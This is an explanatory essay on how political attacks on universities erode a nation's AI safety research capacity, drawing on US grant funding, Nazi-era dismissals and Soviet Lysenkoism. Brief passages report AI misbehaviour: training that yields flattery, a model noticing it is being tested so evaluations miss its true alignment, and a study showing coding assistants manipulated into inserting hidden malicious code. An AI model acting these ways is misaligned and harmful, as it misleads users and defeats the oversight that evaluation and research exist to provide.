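# How political attacks on universities affect a nation's capacity for AI safety research

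## What counts as AI safety research, research capacity and a political attack on universities

AI safety research is research on making AI systems behave as intended, detecting when they do not, and preventing severe harm from them. Universities do part of this work and train many of the people who do the rest. If a government harms its universities, how much AI safety research does the country lose, and for how long?

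Governments have attacked universities many times over the last century, but these cases give only indirect evidence about AI safety research. The field hardly existed before about 2016, so most of the measurements come from other sciences. Companies, charities and government institutes also do safety research, and they might take over work that universities drop. Scholars who emigrate usually keep working elsewhere, so a nation can lose far more than the world does. An estimate has to start from what a country needs in order to do safety research and which government actions damage those things.

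### AI safety research and what it needs

The technical agenda goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which, according to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), set out five problems: harmful side effects, systems that exploit loopholes in their reward, supervision of work too large for people to check, safe exploration, and reliability when conditions change. The field has since widened. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, includes work on monitoring AI systems after release and on preparing society for failures, but leaves out research on AI policy. Much of the technical work is alignment training, interpretability or evaluation, which have different requirements.

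Alignment training tries to give a model the goals and behaviour that its developers intend. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers from a model and mark the better one. Engineers train a second model to predict those choices, then adjust the first model until its answers score well with the second. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines the technique by its use of human preferences as a reward signal. A well-known weakness is that people tend to like answers that agree with them, so the training can produce flattery. Fixing this requires people to rate answers, specialists who can run the training, and a lot of computing power. A university can do this work on a modest open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone may download, but it normally cannot retrain a company's best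 model.

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained model and why it produces its outputs. Access to large models is scarce in this field, because most companies do not let outsiders look at their models' internal calculations, and the largest open-weight models need more hardware than most departments own. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), a main federal funder of university research outside medicine, gave Northeastern University $9 million to build the National Deep Inference Fabric, a shared platform on which researchers anywhere in the country can examine a large model at work. NSF said academia had no such platform. Its developers also thank Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety research, since renamed Coefficient Giving, in *NNsight and NDIF* (2024). The computing time comes partly from a federal programme, according to NSF's *NAIRR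 at 2 years*. The project therefore drew on government money, private money and public computing, and its record does not show whether the private money alone would have been enough.

Evaluation means testing an AI model for dangerous abilities, unsafe behaviour or weak safeguards. Some tests measure ability, for instance with software tasks that take human professionals seconds, minutes or hours. Testing for bad intentions is harder. The Singapore Consensus, by Bengio and colleagues, reports that when Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, examined Anthropic's model Claude 4.6, the model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. Apollo concluded that its results could not offer reliable evidence of how well aligned the model was. Outside testers need skilled people and access to the model, sometimes before release, but usually much less computing power than the developer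 used to train it. They also need independence. A company has a financial interest in the results of its own tests, which is one reason the Singapore Consensus calls for secure third-party access. Governments also run testing bodies, such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute.

The boundaries of AI safety research are unclear, which affects any estimate of how much is lost. With federal computing time, one team built a tool called MalInstructCoder and used it to show that an attacker could manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting hidden malicious code. A funder might classify that work as cybersecurity, so a government could set back AI safety without cancelling any grant that has "AI safety" in its title.

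### The five parts of research capacity

Research capacity consists of the senior researchers, training for new ones, institutions, equipment, money and independence that let a country do research. It differs from output in a given year. A laboratory that loses its funding in March may still publish a full list of papers in December from earlier work. In *NSF Is Making Fewer Grants, Threatening the Future of Scientific Discovery*, Agarwal (2026) reports that Sally Kornbluth, the president of MIT, said the public will feel American funding cuts years later, when the supply of discoveries and trained people has run down.

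Senior researchers choose problems, win grants and know which approaches have already failed. They also train new researchers by supervising them. A doctoral cohort is the group of students who begin a PhD in the same year. If a department admits nobody one autumn, the resulting shortage of graduates appears five or six years later. Doubling admissions the next year makes up for the shortage only if there are enough supervisors.

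Institutions are harder to see. They include departments with a working hiring process, laboratories and computing centres shared by several groups, and the reputation that attracts applicants. Equipment and money are the easiest to count and, in principle, the easiest to replace, although AI equipment ages quickly, so the chips a university fails to buy this year will not be the ones it would want in five years.

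Academic independence is the freedom of scholars and universities to choose questions, staff and conclusions without political direction. For institutions, this is called university autonomy. The Academic Freedom Index (2026), a yearly rating of countries by 2,357 experts, uses UNESCO's definition of autonomy as the degree of self-government that universities need to make decisions about their academic work. This definition allows for public accountability, especially for state money, so an audit of how a university spent a grant does not breach autonomy. Across 179 countries, the index found a correlation of 0.91 between university autonomy and individual scholars' freedom to research and teach, where 1 would be a perfect match. This strong correlation is less decisive than it looks, because both scores are expert judgements and a repressive government is likely to restrict universities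 and individuals together, whichever it starts with.

### Forms of political attack

A political attack on universities is government action that removes scholars, money or independence for political reasons rather than research merit. The most direct form is dismissal, which affects senior researchers first. A government can also impose a doctrine that forbids certain questions or prescribes the answers, as the Soviet state did in genetics, sometimes without dismissing anyone. Closing a university ends its teaching and research and stops it from admitting students. Cancelling grants or refusing to renew them takes away money while the university still formally employs its staff.

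Visa refusals and travel bans keep out foreign students and staff whom a university has already chosen on merit. Recent US proclamations, for example, restrict entry for nationals of 39 countries. Finally, without arresting or firing anyone, a government can set conditions on how a university governs itself. The Academic Freedom Index lists the usual methods: influencing the appointment of university leaders, making funding depend on compliance, and limiting admissions, hiring or the content of research.

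Existing counts of attacks on higher education are a poor measure of how much research a country has lost, because a cancelled lecture and a closed university each count as one incident. Scholars at Risk's *Free to Think 2026* (2026) covers 382 attacks. *"Direct Repression" of Academics on the Rise, Report Finds* (Luckhurst, 2026) reports that they took place in 59 countries and territories between July 2025 and June 2026, and that there were 395 attacks the year before. The attacks range from the assassination of university leaders in Guatemala and Pakistan to a lecture that Banaras Hindu University in India cancelled because the government opposed the speaker. The count also includes dismissals that followed public outrage, in which a government may have played no part.

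Whether a particular cut is an attack or ordinary budget policy is often disputed. Elected governments are entitled to spend less on science and to prefer some subjects to others, so the working test is how the government chose its targets and what procedure it followed. If a legislature cuts every field by a tenth to reduce a deficit, that is budget policy, even if the cuts do serious harm. Freezing one university's grants until it changes whom it admits is an attack, even if the sum is small. Other cases are less clear, such as when an agency drops a subject and calls it a change of priorities. These count as attacks when officials override scientific reviewers or end existing grants because of the politics of the subject or the university.

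Some people would reject this test because they believe universities have silenced conservative and dissenting scholars, so government pressure restores freedom. The Academic Freedom Index sets out that position, then argues against it using the correlation described above. The complaint may be right about particular campuses, but the classification depends on the means a government uses, not on whether its grievance is sound. If a government cancels a physics department's grants because it believes the department is intolerant, physics research is still lost.

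Ordinary budget cuts are still useful evidence of how political attacks affect research capacity, because a laboratory that loses its grant loses the same students whatever the motive for the cut. The motive matters more for researchers' independence. Researchers who conclude that funding now depends on political favour may drop a risky topic without being told to, and counts of cancelled grants miss that loss.

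### How federal money supports an American laboratory

In the United States, a political attack on universities works mainly through research grants. A professor sends a proposal to an agency such as the National Science Foundation (NSF), which asks other scientists in the field to assess it, a process called peer review. NSF's reviewers judge proposals on intellectual merit and broader impacts (benefit to society). Computer science, including much university research on AI, goes through NSF's computing directorate, CISE. The directorate covers work from the foundations of machine learning to shared supercomputing, according to NSF's *Directorate for Computer and Information Science and Engineering (CISE)*.

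The Association of American Universities, which represents leading research universities, reports in *Frequently Asked Questions about Facilities and Administrative (F&A) Costs* that the federal government paid for almost $65 billion of university research in the 2024 fiscal year, or 55 percent of the total. Universities covered about a quarter themselves, foundations paid 6 percent and businesses paid 5 percent. AI safety has unusually generous private backers, so its funding mix may be different, but its researchers work in departments that depend on the general mix.

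A grant has two parts. Direct costs pay for the project: salaries, equipment, supplies, travel. Indirect costs pay for what many projects share, such as buildings, data networks, safety and the staff who handle compliance. AAU gives a sample budget for a biomedical laboratory:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Professor leading the project | $60,000 |
| Technicians and staff scientists | $130,000 |
| Postdoctoral researchers and graduate students | $115,000 |
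| Graduate tuition | $20,000 |
| Supplies, travel and equipment | $120,000 |
| Direct costs | $445,000 |
| Indirect costs | $182,500 |
| Total | $627,500 |

This university has a negotiated indirect rate of 50 percent, which the government applies only to the $365,000 left after it excludes tuition and equipment. Indirect costs are therefore 29 percent of the project's total. A computing laboratory would usually spend less of its budget on supplies and more on people.

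A doctoral student in the sciences usually pays no tuition and receives a stipend, a modest salary for living costs. The supervisor's grant often covers both as direct costs, so a professor who does not expect a grant may have to turn applicants away. Some students have fellowships instead, and NSF awarded a record 2,599 in 2026, but a fellowship does not pay for the laboratory. The timing of a grant matters as much as the amount. Agarwal, writing for AAU, describes a researcher whom NSF had told to expect two awards in spring 2025. The money never came, and the researcher let go a senior postdoc and a full-time staff member, losing the capacity to train the usual ten to twelve undergraduate assistants.

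A government can also affect students by cutting a grant's indirect costs, even if it leaves the money for their pay alone. Halving the indirect rate in the sample budget would remove $91,250, about four-fifths of what the grant spends on postdocs and graduate students. The university would have to find that money elsewhere or do less research. People disagree about how much of such a cut universities could absorb. AAU, which has an obvious interest in the matter, says they already cover $7.1 billion a year in indirect costs that the government does not repay. Good Science Project's *Everything You Always Wanted to Know About Indirect Costs* criticizes universities for rarely publishing what goes into these costs, which leads outsiders to suspect that they are hiding something.

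### How a natural experiment isolates an effect

Even when we know what a cut removed, it is hard to tell how it affected research, because output changes for many reasons and we can't observe what would have happened without the cut. Economists and historians therefore look for natural experiments, which are events that affect some groups but not similar ones, so that comparing the groups shows the event's effect.

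In a hypothetical example, a government dismisses a quarter of the staff in physics department A and leaves department B in the same country alone.

| | Papers a year before | Papers a year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department A | 40 | 30 | −10 |
| Department B | 30 | 36 | +6 |

Department A published 10 fewer papers a year after the dismissals, but the estimated loss is 16 because physics was growing. Department B's output rose by 6 papers, and with the same growth A would have reached 46 instead of 30. To compare this loss with losses in fields where people publish more or less often, researchers may convert it into standard deviations, which measure how much a quantity typically varies around its average. If departments' output typically varies by 8 papers, a loss of 16 is two standard deviations, which is very large.

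The result depends on assuming that A and B would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Researchers check whether the two moved together in the years before the dismissals, and they use dozens of departments because any single pair could differ by chance. The assumption can still be wrong without anyone noticing. Growth might be proportional, in which case A would have risen by a fifth, like B, and the loss is 18 papers. Or the government may have targeted a department that was already declining, in which case the comparison will attribute to the dismissals a decline that began before them.

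Movement of scholars between the two groups causes a different error. Suppose 3 of B's new papers come from scholars whom A dismissed and B hired. B's own growth was then only 3 papers, so A would have reached 43 and its loss is 13. The country lost 10, because 3 of those 13 papers were published at B instead. If the scholars had gone abroad and published the same 3 papers there, the country would have lost 13 and the world 10.

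A natural experiment also cannot detect harm that affects every department equally. If fear of the next round of dismissals reduced each department's output by 5 papers a year, the difference between them would not change. This is a serious limit in the United States, where the pressure since 2025 has reached so many universities at once that it is hard to find an unaffected department for comparison.

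## Germany from 1933: dismissed scientists and the departments they left

After the Nazis took power in 1933, some German university departments lost more than half their scientists, while others, sometimes at the same university, lost none. Economists have used the departments that lost nobody as a comparison group to trace the effects of the dismissals over almost fifty years. A comparison group like this is hard to find in the United States today.

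### Whom the government dismissed

The government passed the Law for the Restoration of the Professional Civil Service on 7 April 1933, just over two months after taking power. Most German professors were civil servants, so the law applied to them directly, and further ordinances extended it to other university teachers. The law forced civil servants "not of Aryan descent" into retirement. A decree defined anyone with even one Jewish grandparent as non-Aryan, so professors who were baptised Christians lost their posts too. Another clause covered people whose past politics put their loyalty in doubt, and the government used it to dismiss every member of the Communist Party.

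At first the law spared Jewish officials who had held their posts since August 1914, had fought at the front in the First World War, or had lost a father or son in it. Many of them left anyway, including the Nobel laureates James Franck and Fritz Haber. The Reich citizenship laws ended the exemption in 1935. After Germany annexed Austria in 1938, the government applied the same rules to Austrian universities.

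German universities lost 1,111 researchers in 1933 and 1934, about 15 percent of the total, according to a 1937 count that Fabian Waldinger cites in *Quality Matters* (2010). Historians estimate that about four-fifths of the dismissed mathematicians and 87 percent of the dismissed chemists were Jewish or of Jewish descent, while Jews made up about 0.7 percent of the German population. The government dismissed the rest for their politics.

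*Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger, 2012) counts the dismissals in three subjects from 1933 to 1940, including those in Austria. The last two columns show how much of each subject's work in leading journals from 1928 to 1932 came from the dismissed scientists.

| Subject | Scientists dismissed | Share of scientists | Share of papers | Share of citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 51 | 15.0% | 23.8% | 64.0% |
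| Chemistry | 69 | 14.1% | 22.0% | 23.4% |
| Mathematics | 43 | 18.7% | 31.0% | 61.3% |

The government dismissed scientists for their ancestry or politics, and in doing so removed many of Germany's best. Eleven of those dismissed had won a Nobel Prize or would later win one. The dismissed mathematicians also had more of their careers ahead of them, with an average age of 43, compared with 50 for those who stayed.

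Most of the dismissed scientists emigrated quickly, and most of those found university posts abroad. William Beveridge, the director of the London School of Economics, set up an organisation to help them in April 1933. People in the United States and the exiles themselves later set up similar organisations. Famous scholars often needed no help, but older and less well-known ones struggled. Many spent years in temporary posts in countries that Germany later invaded, and had to flee again. Of the few who stayed in Germany, most died in concentration camps or killed themselves.

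The losses varied widely between departments. Heidelberg lost three of its five mathematicians and two of its 19 chemists, but none of its physicists. Göttingen, one of the world's leading centres of mathematics, lost ten mathematicians, about three-fifths of the department. In 1934 the Nazi education minister, Bernhard Rust, asked the Göttingen mathematician David Hilbert how mathematics was doing there now that it was free of Jewish influence. Hilbert replied that there was "really none any more".

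### Dismissals compared with bombing

Waldinger wanted to know whether science depends more on people or on facilities. This is usually hard to tell, because good scientists attract money for laboratories and good laboratories attract scientists. But German universities lost people and buildings in separate events. The government dismissed scientists between 1933 and 1940, and Allied bombing destroyed university buildings between 1940 and 1945. Which departments were bombed was largely a matter of chance, because no Allied directive listed universities as targets and bombers were too inaccurate to pick out a particular building. In 1941 only about a fifth of them came within five miles of their target.

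To measure the dismissals, Waldinger used a directory of German-speaking scholars to list the staff of physics, chemistry and mathematics departments in 1926, 1931, 1940, 1950, 1961, 1970 and 1980. The data cover 5,716 scientists in 105 departments at 35 universities. For each of these years, Waldinger counted the papers that each department's members had published in leading journals over about five years. Waldinger took the figures for bomb damage from university archives, because departments had reported their losses in detail when they applied for money and materials to rebuild.

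*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) reports that losing 10 percent of its scientists reduced a department's output by about 0.2 standard deviations, and that the reduction persisted. Losing 10 percent of its buildings reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations, but only temporarily.

A standard deviation here is the typical difference in output between departments in the same subject. Converting a loss of 0.2 standard deviations into a percentage requires knowing both how much the department published and how widely departments differed. If the average physics department publishes 40 papers in five years and the standard deviation is 30, the loss is 6 papers. That is 15 percent of the average department's output, but 10 percent for a department that publishes 60 papers and half for one that publishes 12.

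Waldinger estimated the effect of losing one scientist, which is a "10 percent" loss only in a department of about ten, the average size in 1931. The method also assumes that each further loss does the same harm. On that assumption, Göttingen's loss of ten mathematicians would mean a fall of about two standard deviations, enough to move a leading department to the middle of the field or below.

The effect of losing one scientist stayed between about 0.17 and 0.28 standard deviations at every date from 1940 to 1980. The data end there, so they do not show whether or when the gap closed. By contrast, bombed departments were publishing about as much as the others by 1961. In 1970 they were slightly ahead, possibly because rebuilding had given them better facilities, although the evidence for this is weak.

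The evidence that losing scientists hurt departments for longer than losing buildings is stronger than the evidence that the initial effect was four times as large. Records of bomb damage were often imprecise, which tends to make the estimated effect too small. When Waldinger corrected for this with a separate set of damage records, the estimated effect of losing a tenth of the buildings rose to 0.13 standard deviations in 1950 and was still 0.11 in 1961. Universities also limited the effect of the bombing by sharing the surviving buildings, whereas a physicist could not fill in for a chemist. But in every version of the analysis, the bombed departments had recovered by 1970.

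Between 1926 and 1931, output in the departments that employed many Jewish scientists followed the same trend as output in other departments, which is evidence that these departments were not going to decline anyway. Waldinger's result for dismissals also changed little when he controlled for postwar Allied occupation zones, the arms industry in each city, new universities nearby, distance from the Iron Curtain and the disappearance of each city's Jewish population, or when he left out East Germany and Austria.

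Waldinger estimated that the dismissals reduced the affected departments' output in leading journals by 9,576 papers between 1933 and 1980, or a third. Wartime bombing reduced output by 1,028 papers between 1944 and 1980, or 5.7 percent. The dismissed scientists' own work accounts for only 1,181 of the 9,576 papers, so most of the loss came from the weakness of the departments in later decades.

These totals do not measure what Germany as a whole lost. A gifted young chemist who chose an intact department over a weakened one widened the gap between them without harming German chemistry, which makes the national loss smaller than the sum of the departments' losses. On the other hand, comparing departments misses the harm that the war and Nazi rule did to all of them. *Peer Effects in Science* (Waldinger, 2009) notes that careful quantitative studies find that the dismissals played only a modest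 part in Germany's loss of its scientific lead to the United States.

### Why the departments did not recover

The gap in output lasted mainly because the departments went on hiring weaker scientists. They were also smaller than they would otherwise have been until 1970, but their output was still lower in 1980, after they had regained their size.

The damage to a department depended heavily on which scientists it lost. Waldinger ranked scientists by how often others had cited the work they published before the dismissals. Losing any one scientist lowered a department's output by about 0.2 standard deviations, while losing one from the top 5 percent lowered it by 0.7 to 1.6. Losing less eminent scientists also reduced output, since the effect remained when Waldinger excluded the top 5 percent.

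Besides doing their own research, leading scientists attract other good scientists. Before 1933 Hilbert helped bring the physicist Max Born to Göttingen, and Born then used his influence to hire James Franck. Born and Franck both won Nobel Prizes. When Göttingen lost them in 1933, it also lost the people most able to recruit scientists of their caliber.

Across departments, the average quality of later hires fell by 0.05 to 0.06 standard deviations for each scientist lost, and the decline was still present among those hired in the 1970s. It was larger after the loss of a star scientist. Weak training also lowered the quality of hires, because German universities often employed their own former students. Among mathematicians who took a doctorate between 1912 and 1940 and later worked at a German university, nearly a fifth had returned to the one that trained them.

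After 1945, most scientists from the universities in Breslau and Königsberg, cities that had become part of Poland and the Soviet Union, had to find university posts in what remained of Germany. The weakened departments could have hired the best of them, so a shortage of good candidates does not explain why these departments stayed weak. In an interview for Clarivate's *Web of Science Backfiles Illuminate a Dark Past*, Waldinger suggested that such departments may no longer be able to recognise good people, or that good people may not want to join them. The data cannot separate these two explanations, which would call for different remedies. Outside experts on hiring committees might help with poor judgement, but they would do little for a department that nobody wants to join.

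### Students, colleagues and co-authors

The dismissals also affected people who kept their places, and doctoral students suffered most. Waldinger's *Quality Matters* follows all 690 students who took a doctorate in mathematics at a German university between 1923 and 1938. They had all finished their careers by the time of the study, so it could cover their whole working lives. It compares students in departments that lost eminent professors with those in departments that did not, and measures a department's quality by how often other researchers had cited its professors' earlier work.

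In this study the standard deviation measures the quality of the professors, not a department's output. A fall of one standard deviation in quality had these effects on a student's prospects:

| Outcome | Average for all students | Effect of the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a leading journal | 24% | −13 percentage points |
| Became a full professor | 19% | −10 percentage points |
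| Published work that others later cited | 30% | −16 percentage points |
| Citations over a lifetime | 11.2 | −6.3 |

These effects are large, each about half of the average or more. Times Higher Education reported that careers suffered most among students who had worked under highly cited professors. The true harm was probably greater, because the data leave out students who gave up before finishing.

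Most of the dismissed professors' posts stayed empty for years, much longer than a student needed to write a dissertation. The government had officially retired many of these professors, so it owed them pensions, and the German states did not want to pay both a pension and a new salary for the same chair. A university could appoint a successor only if the dismissed professor gave up the pension.

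Established professors who lost colleagues in their own department, by contrast, went on publishing as much as professors elsewhere. Waldinger's *Peer Effects in Science* (2012) followed all the physicists, chemists and mathematicians who taught at the 33 German universities between 1925 and 1938. The result held even for the loss of colleagues with the same specialism, such as theoretical physics. The study also found that even very eminent scientists had no effect on the output of the colleagues around them.

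When a scientist lost a co-author of average quality, output did fall, by about 13 percent in physics and 16.5 percent in chemistry, according to the 2009 draft. Mathematicians wrote too few papers together for a similar test. The effect appeared only if the pair had written something together in the four years before the dismissal, and it was larger if the lost co-author was especially good. Many of these co-authors worked at different universities, so output also fell in departments that had not dismissed anyone, and a comparison between departments slightly understates the harm.

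An article on the economics site VoxEU suggests that earlier studies disagreed about the value of colleagues because they defined the word differently. A professor may lose little when someone in the same department leaves, but a lot when a mentor or regular collaborator does. A study of Soviet mathematicians found the same contrast.

These findings also explain how a department could decline for decades without an obvious collapse at the start. In the years just after 1933 the remaining professors published at their usual rate, so their papers would have shown very little of the effect of the dismissals in 1936. The damage appeared later, in the careers of students who had lost their supervisors and in the weaker scientists the department hired next.

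### What the United States gained and what the world lost

By 1944 about 133,000 German Jews had sought refuge in the United States, roughly 2,400 of them academics. The country also took the largest share of the dismissed mathematicians. *German Jewish émigrés and US invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2014) examines how much American science gained, using chemistry because patents are a good record of new inventions in that field. Physics would have been harder to measure because several émigré physicists worked on the atomic bomb, and their results were often secret and rarely led to patents, as a research brief from the Cato Institute explains.

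The economists studied 166 technology classes in the US patent system in which German or Austrian academic chemists had patented. After 1933, patents by American inventors rose 31 percent in the émigrés' fields relative to the fields of other German chemists.

That comparison would exaggerate the effect if the émigrés had moved into fields that were about to grow anyway. The economists therefore used the fields that the dismissed chemists had worked in before 1933, when they could not have been choosing a subject to suit the American market. This method gave an increase of 71 percent. The estimate may be higher than the first because antisemitism kept émigrés out of the most promising areas. The chemical company Du Pont turned away Carl Neuberg, a founder of modern biochemistry, reportedly because he looked too Jewish, and American universities accepted biochemists but not organic chemists.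 The two estimates are far apart, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but both are large.

The émigrés drew new people into their fields, much as Hilbert and Born had drawn people to Göttingen, rather than making established American inventors more productive. Most of the newcomers had never patented in any of the 166 classes, so they had not switched from another of these fields, though some may have given up other kinds of work. The benefits also took time. The émigrés' co-inventors became much more active after 1940 and kept patenting through the 1950s, and people who had worked with those co-inventors remained more productive through the 1960s.

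Germany's loss was therefore different from the world's. A national loss is research that a country no longer produces, while a global loss is research that nobody produces. When a chemist moves from Berlin to New York and works just as well there, only Germany loses, and the world may even gain if the chemist also attracts Americans into the field.

Some of the scientific capacity Germany lost after 1933 was lost to the world as a whole. Some scientists died because of the persecution. Others spent their best years in temporary jobs, and emigrant professors could rarely keep supervising the students they had left behind. Immigrant scientists may also crowd out researchers in the countries that receive them. VoxEU's article cites work by Borjas and Doran, who found that competition from highly skilled immigrants reduced the productivity of researchers already in the field.

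Subtracting the American gain from the German loss does not give the global loss, because one study counts papers in German and Austrian departments and the other counts American patents in certain areas of chemistry. The studies do show that a country's loss can differ greatly from the world's. Which loss matters depends on the purpose. A cure for a disease is useful wherever someone discovers it, but a government that wants its own experts to test AI models gets less help from a scientist who has moved abroad.

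### How far the German case applies today

Waldinger thinks the results apply more widely. German mathematicians of the 1920s and 1930s published in academic journals, went to conferences and wrote letters of recommendation very similar to modern ones. Their departments also attracted ambitious students from weaker universities, as leading American departments do now. A study of present-day life scientists, which Waldinger cites, supports the finding about co-authors. It found that a researcher's output fell by 5 to 10 percent after a prolific co-author died. Emigration may do less harm than death, since colleagues in different countries can now work together every day.

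The form of the attack limits the comparison more. The Nazi government expelled whole groups permanently and also kept out the next generation. A law of 25 April 1933 limited Jews to 1.5 percent of new students, and after April 1937 they could not earn a doctorate. The people in Waldinger's data were university teachers who lost their posts and laboratories and usually had to emigrate. A government that cancels a grant leaves the professor in place and harms students and junior staff first. The figure of 0.2 standard deviations therefore describes the effect of losing a senior researcher, and it would be a mistake to apply it to every cancelled grant.

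German science was also small. The government removed 163 physicists, chemists and mathematicians, and because the average department had only about ten scientists, one departure could end a line of research. A modern department with 60 professors would usually have someone else who could supervise the same students. The German result may be a better guide to small specialisms within such departments, where one or two people do most of the training. AI safety is often one of these specialisms.

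The comparison is weakest on equipment. The bombed departments recovered partly because the authorities paid to rebuild them, and most universities still did not finish rebuilding until the late 1950s. Some made their students help, and Bonn, Karlsruhe and Hannover required up to 1,000 hours of labour. Bombing did no more harm in chemistry, which needs laboratories, than in mathematics, which barely does, but there were too few departments in each subject to establish whether the need for laboratories made a difference.

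Waldinger warns against relying on the result for buildings. Waldinger wrote on an LSE blog that science now depends much more on expensive equipment such as particle accelerators, so it is "not entirely clear" how much the findings can inform current policy. The 2012 draft adds that the effects of losing such equipment may last longer than they did in post-war Germany. In the Clarivate interview, Waldinger said that much of this work applies today "at least qualitatively". That is reasonable for the loss of people, but the quick recovery of the bombed departments is a poorer guide for any field whose equipment costs more than a university can afford to replace.

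## Ideological control of research in the Soviet Union and the United States, 1930s to 1960s

The German government damaged science mainly by removing people. Between the 1930s and the 1960s, the Soviet and American governments also drove scholars out, but they put much of their pressure on what the remaining scholars could study, teach or say, even as both countries spent more on science. Historians have studied these cases mostly through archives, letters and memoirs. Measurements like Waldinger's are scarce, and the most important is an American survey from 1955.

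### Lysenko and the ban on genetics

Soviet genetics was among the strongest in the world in the 1920s. Its leading figure, the plant scientist Nikolai Vavilov, travelled to about 50 countries to collect seeds for breeding better crops, and American geneticists came to work in Soviet laboratories. The government supported the field because it hoped for bigger harvests. When Stalin forced peasants onto collective farms at the end of the decade, agriculture fell into crisis, and officials began to demand quick results.

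Trofim Lysenko, a young agronomist from a Ukrainian peasant family, promoted vernalization, which meant chilling the seeds of winter crops so that farmers could sow them in spring. Experienced breeders thought it promising and advised thorough tests, but the government ordered farms to adopt it in 1931. By 1935 it had proved laborious and had sometimes done harm by reducing germination, as Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky recount in *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (2019). Lysenko blamed enemies for the failure. His school also taught that the right treatment could change a plant's heredity, and it denied that genes exist.

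Opposing Lysenko became dangerous. Between 1936 and 1938, during Stalin's Great Purge, the state shot 12 of the 52 full members of the Lenin All-Union Academy of Agricultural Sciences. Lysenko became the academy's president in 1938. The police arrested Vavilov in 1940, and he died of starvation in prison in 1943. At Vavilov's plant institute, at least ten leading researchers were shot or died in prison, 12 more spent years in prison or exile, and over 26 lost their jobs. Borinskaya and colleagues note that this one institute suffered more than all of German biology under the Nazis, who murdered two biologists and dismissed 39.

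Even so, universities kept teaching genetics and biologists kept criticising Lysenko until 1948. In October 1947 Lysenko wrote to Stalin asking for help against the geneticists. Stalin promised the Party's support and personally reviewed the speech Lysenko would give to the agricultural academy the next summer. About 700 people attended the session, which ran from 31 July to 7 August 1948. Eight of the 56 speakers defended genetics. In closing, Lysenko announced that the Party's Central Committee had approved his report, so everyone present understood that his theory was now official doctrine. Three of the eight recanted at once and four later. The last, Joseph Rapoport, refused. The Party expelled him, and he could not return to science for ten years.

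On 23 August the minister of higher education ordered universities to dismiss everyone who had actively opposed Lysenko's school. Officials withdrew and destroyed textbooks, and laboratories lost the mutant strains their experiments depended on. Vladimir Strunnikov, who led an Academy of Sciences commission on the history of Soviet genetics, counted 127 teachers dismissed that autumn, 66 of them professors. He estimated that several thousand people were dismissed, demoted or removed from leadership after the session. This figure is much less precise, and it combines people who lost their livelihoods with people who lost only a position of authority.

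The universities kept their biology departments. Lysenko's chief ideologist, Isai Prezent, took over the biology faculty at Moscow State University, and Lysenko himself became head of genetics and breeding at the country's main agricultural college. Genetics departments with salaried professors still existed in 1949, but none of the professors could teach genetics. The research institutes of the Academy of Sciences lost fewer people. The Academy's president was Vavilov's brother Sergei, a physicist. He wrote in his diary that everything was "so sad and shameful," but he publicly accepted Lysenko's doctrine and in return kept control of the purge at the institutes.

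Some researchers hid what they were doing. Pavel Luk'ianenko, who had used genetic methods to breed a high-yield wheat, told the 1948 session that the work followed Lysenko's school. In Eastern Europe, where Lysenko's doctrine also became compulsory, geneticists disguised their research as radiation biology or work on microbes, and doctors classed theirs as paediatrics or pathology, according to *Recorded interviews with human and medical geneticists*. This kept some skills alive, but the geneticists could not openly recruit students to their subject or criticise each other's work.

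### How long Soviet genetics took to recover

Stalin died in 1953, but Lysenko soon won the support of his successor, Nikita Khrushchev. Geneticists found powerful allies among physicists. In 1955 more than 300 scientists, including the physicist Lev Landau and the heads of the nuclear and space programmes, signed a letter asking the Party leadership to end Lysenko's dominance. Over the next two years physics institutes began hosting genetics laboratories, and the Academy of Sciences opened an Institute of Cytology and Genetics in Novosibirsk.

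The mathematician Sergei Sobolev, whom the state had honoured for his part in building nuclear weapons, defended genetics, according to *Sobolev of the Euler School* (2008). Such support gave geneticists only limited protection. In June 1959 Khrushchev publicly reprimanded the academy's Siberian leaders for choosing a prominent geneticist, Nikolai Dubinin, to run the Novosibirsk institute.

The first new genetics textbook appeared in 1963, 15 years after the 1948 session. Genetics returned to the curriculum only after the Party removed Khrushchev in October 1964. Lysenko's followers still ran departments, faculties and several universities, where they trained more people like themselves, much as weakened departments in Germany had gone on hiring weaker scientists. Pavel Lobanov, who had chaired the 1948 session, was president of the agricultural academy from 1965 to 1978.

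The state also kept punishing people who examined what had happened. *Human genetics in troubled times and places* describes how the authorities locked the biochemist Zhores Medvedev in a psychiatric hospital after his history of the affair appeared in English, and later expelled him from the country.

When Lysenko died in 1976, Time reported that he had set Soviet genetics back "nearly a generation". That is a journalist's judgement, but it is plausible because the 16-year ban covered the period when researchers elsewhere worked out the structure of DNA and began to decipher the genetic code. Soviet biologists therefore missed the start of molecular biology.

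Publication and citation counts are consistent with a long delay in Soviet biology. *National publication and citation comparisons* (Narin and Carpenter, 1975) ranked the Soviet Union high in the world in chemistry, moderate in physics and low in biology for 1972. *The Russians Are Coming!* (Garfield, 1990) listed the 100 Soviet scientists whom others cited most for papers published between 1973 and 1988. Physicists were the largest group, with 35 places to life scientists' 32, whereas life scientists usually dominate such lists. The list is a rough guide, because most of the citations came from Soviet papers, whose authors were expected to cite influential people.

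These figures don't isolate the effect of the ban. When Garfield asked Medvedev to explain the lead in physics, Medvedev pointed to ideological interference in biology but also to Stalin's enormous spending on the atomic bomb. The CIA's *A Study of Soviet Science* (1985), which used interviews with nearly 100 American scientists, most of them in the physical sciences, rated Soviet molecular biology well behind the West and attributed much of the gap to poor equipment. The ban clearly did severe harm to genetics, but it is unknown how much of the wider weakness of Soviet biology it caused.

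Genetics was not typical of Soviet science. Kragh (2012), in *The Universe, the Cold War, and Dialectical Materialism*, stresses that repression did not cause a general decline, and Soviet physicists won Nobel Prizes in 1958, 1962 and 1964. According to Borinskaya and colleagues, the Party planned a similar session to condemn quantum physics and relativity, and dropped it only because nuclear research mattered to the military, an advantage that genetics lacked.

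### Why cybernetics recovered faster

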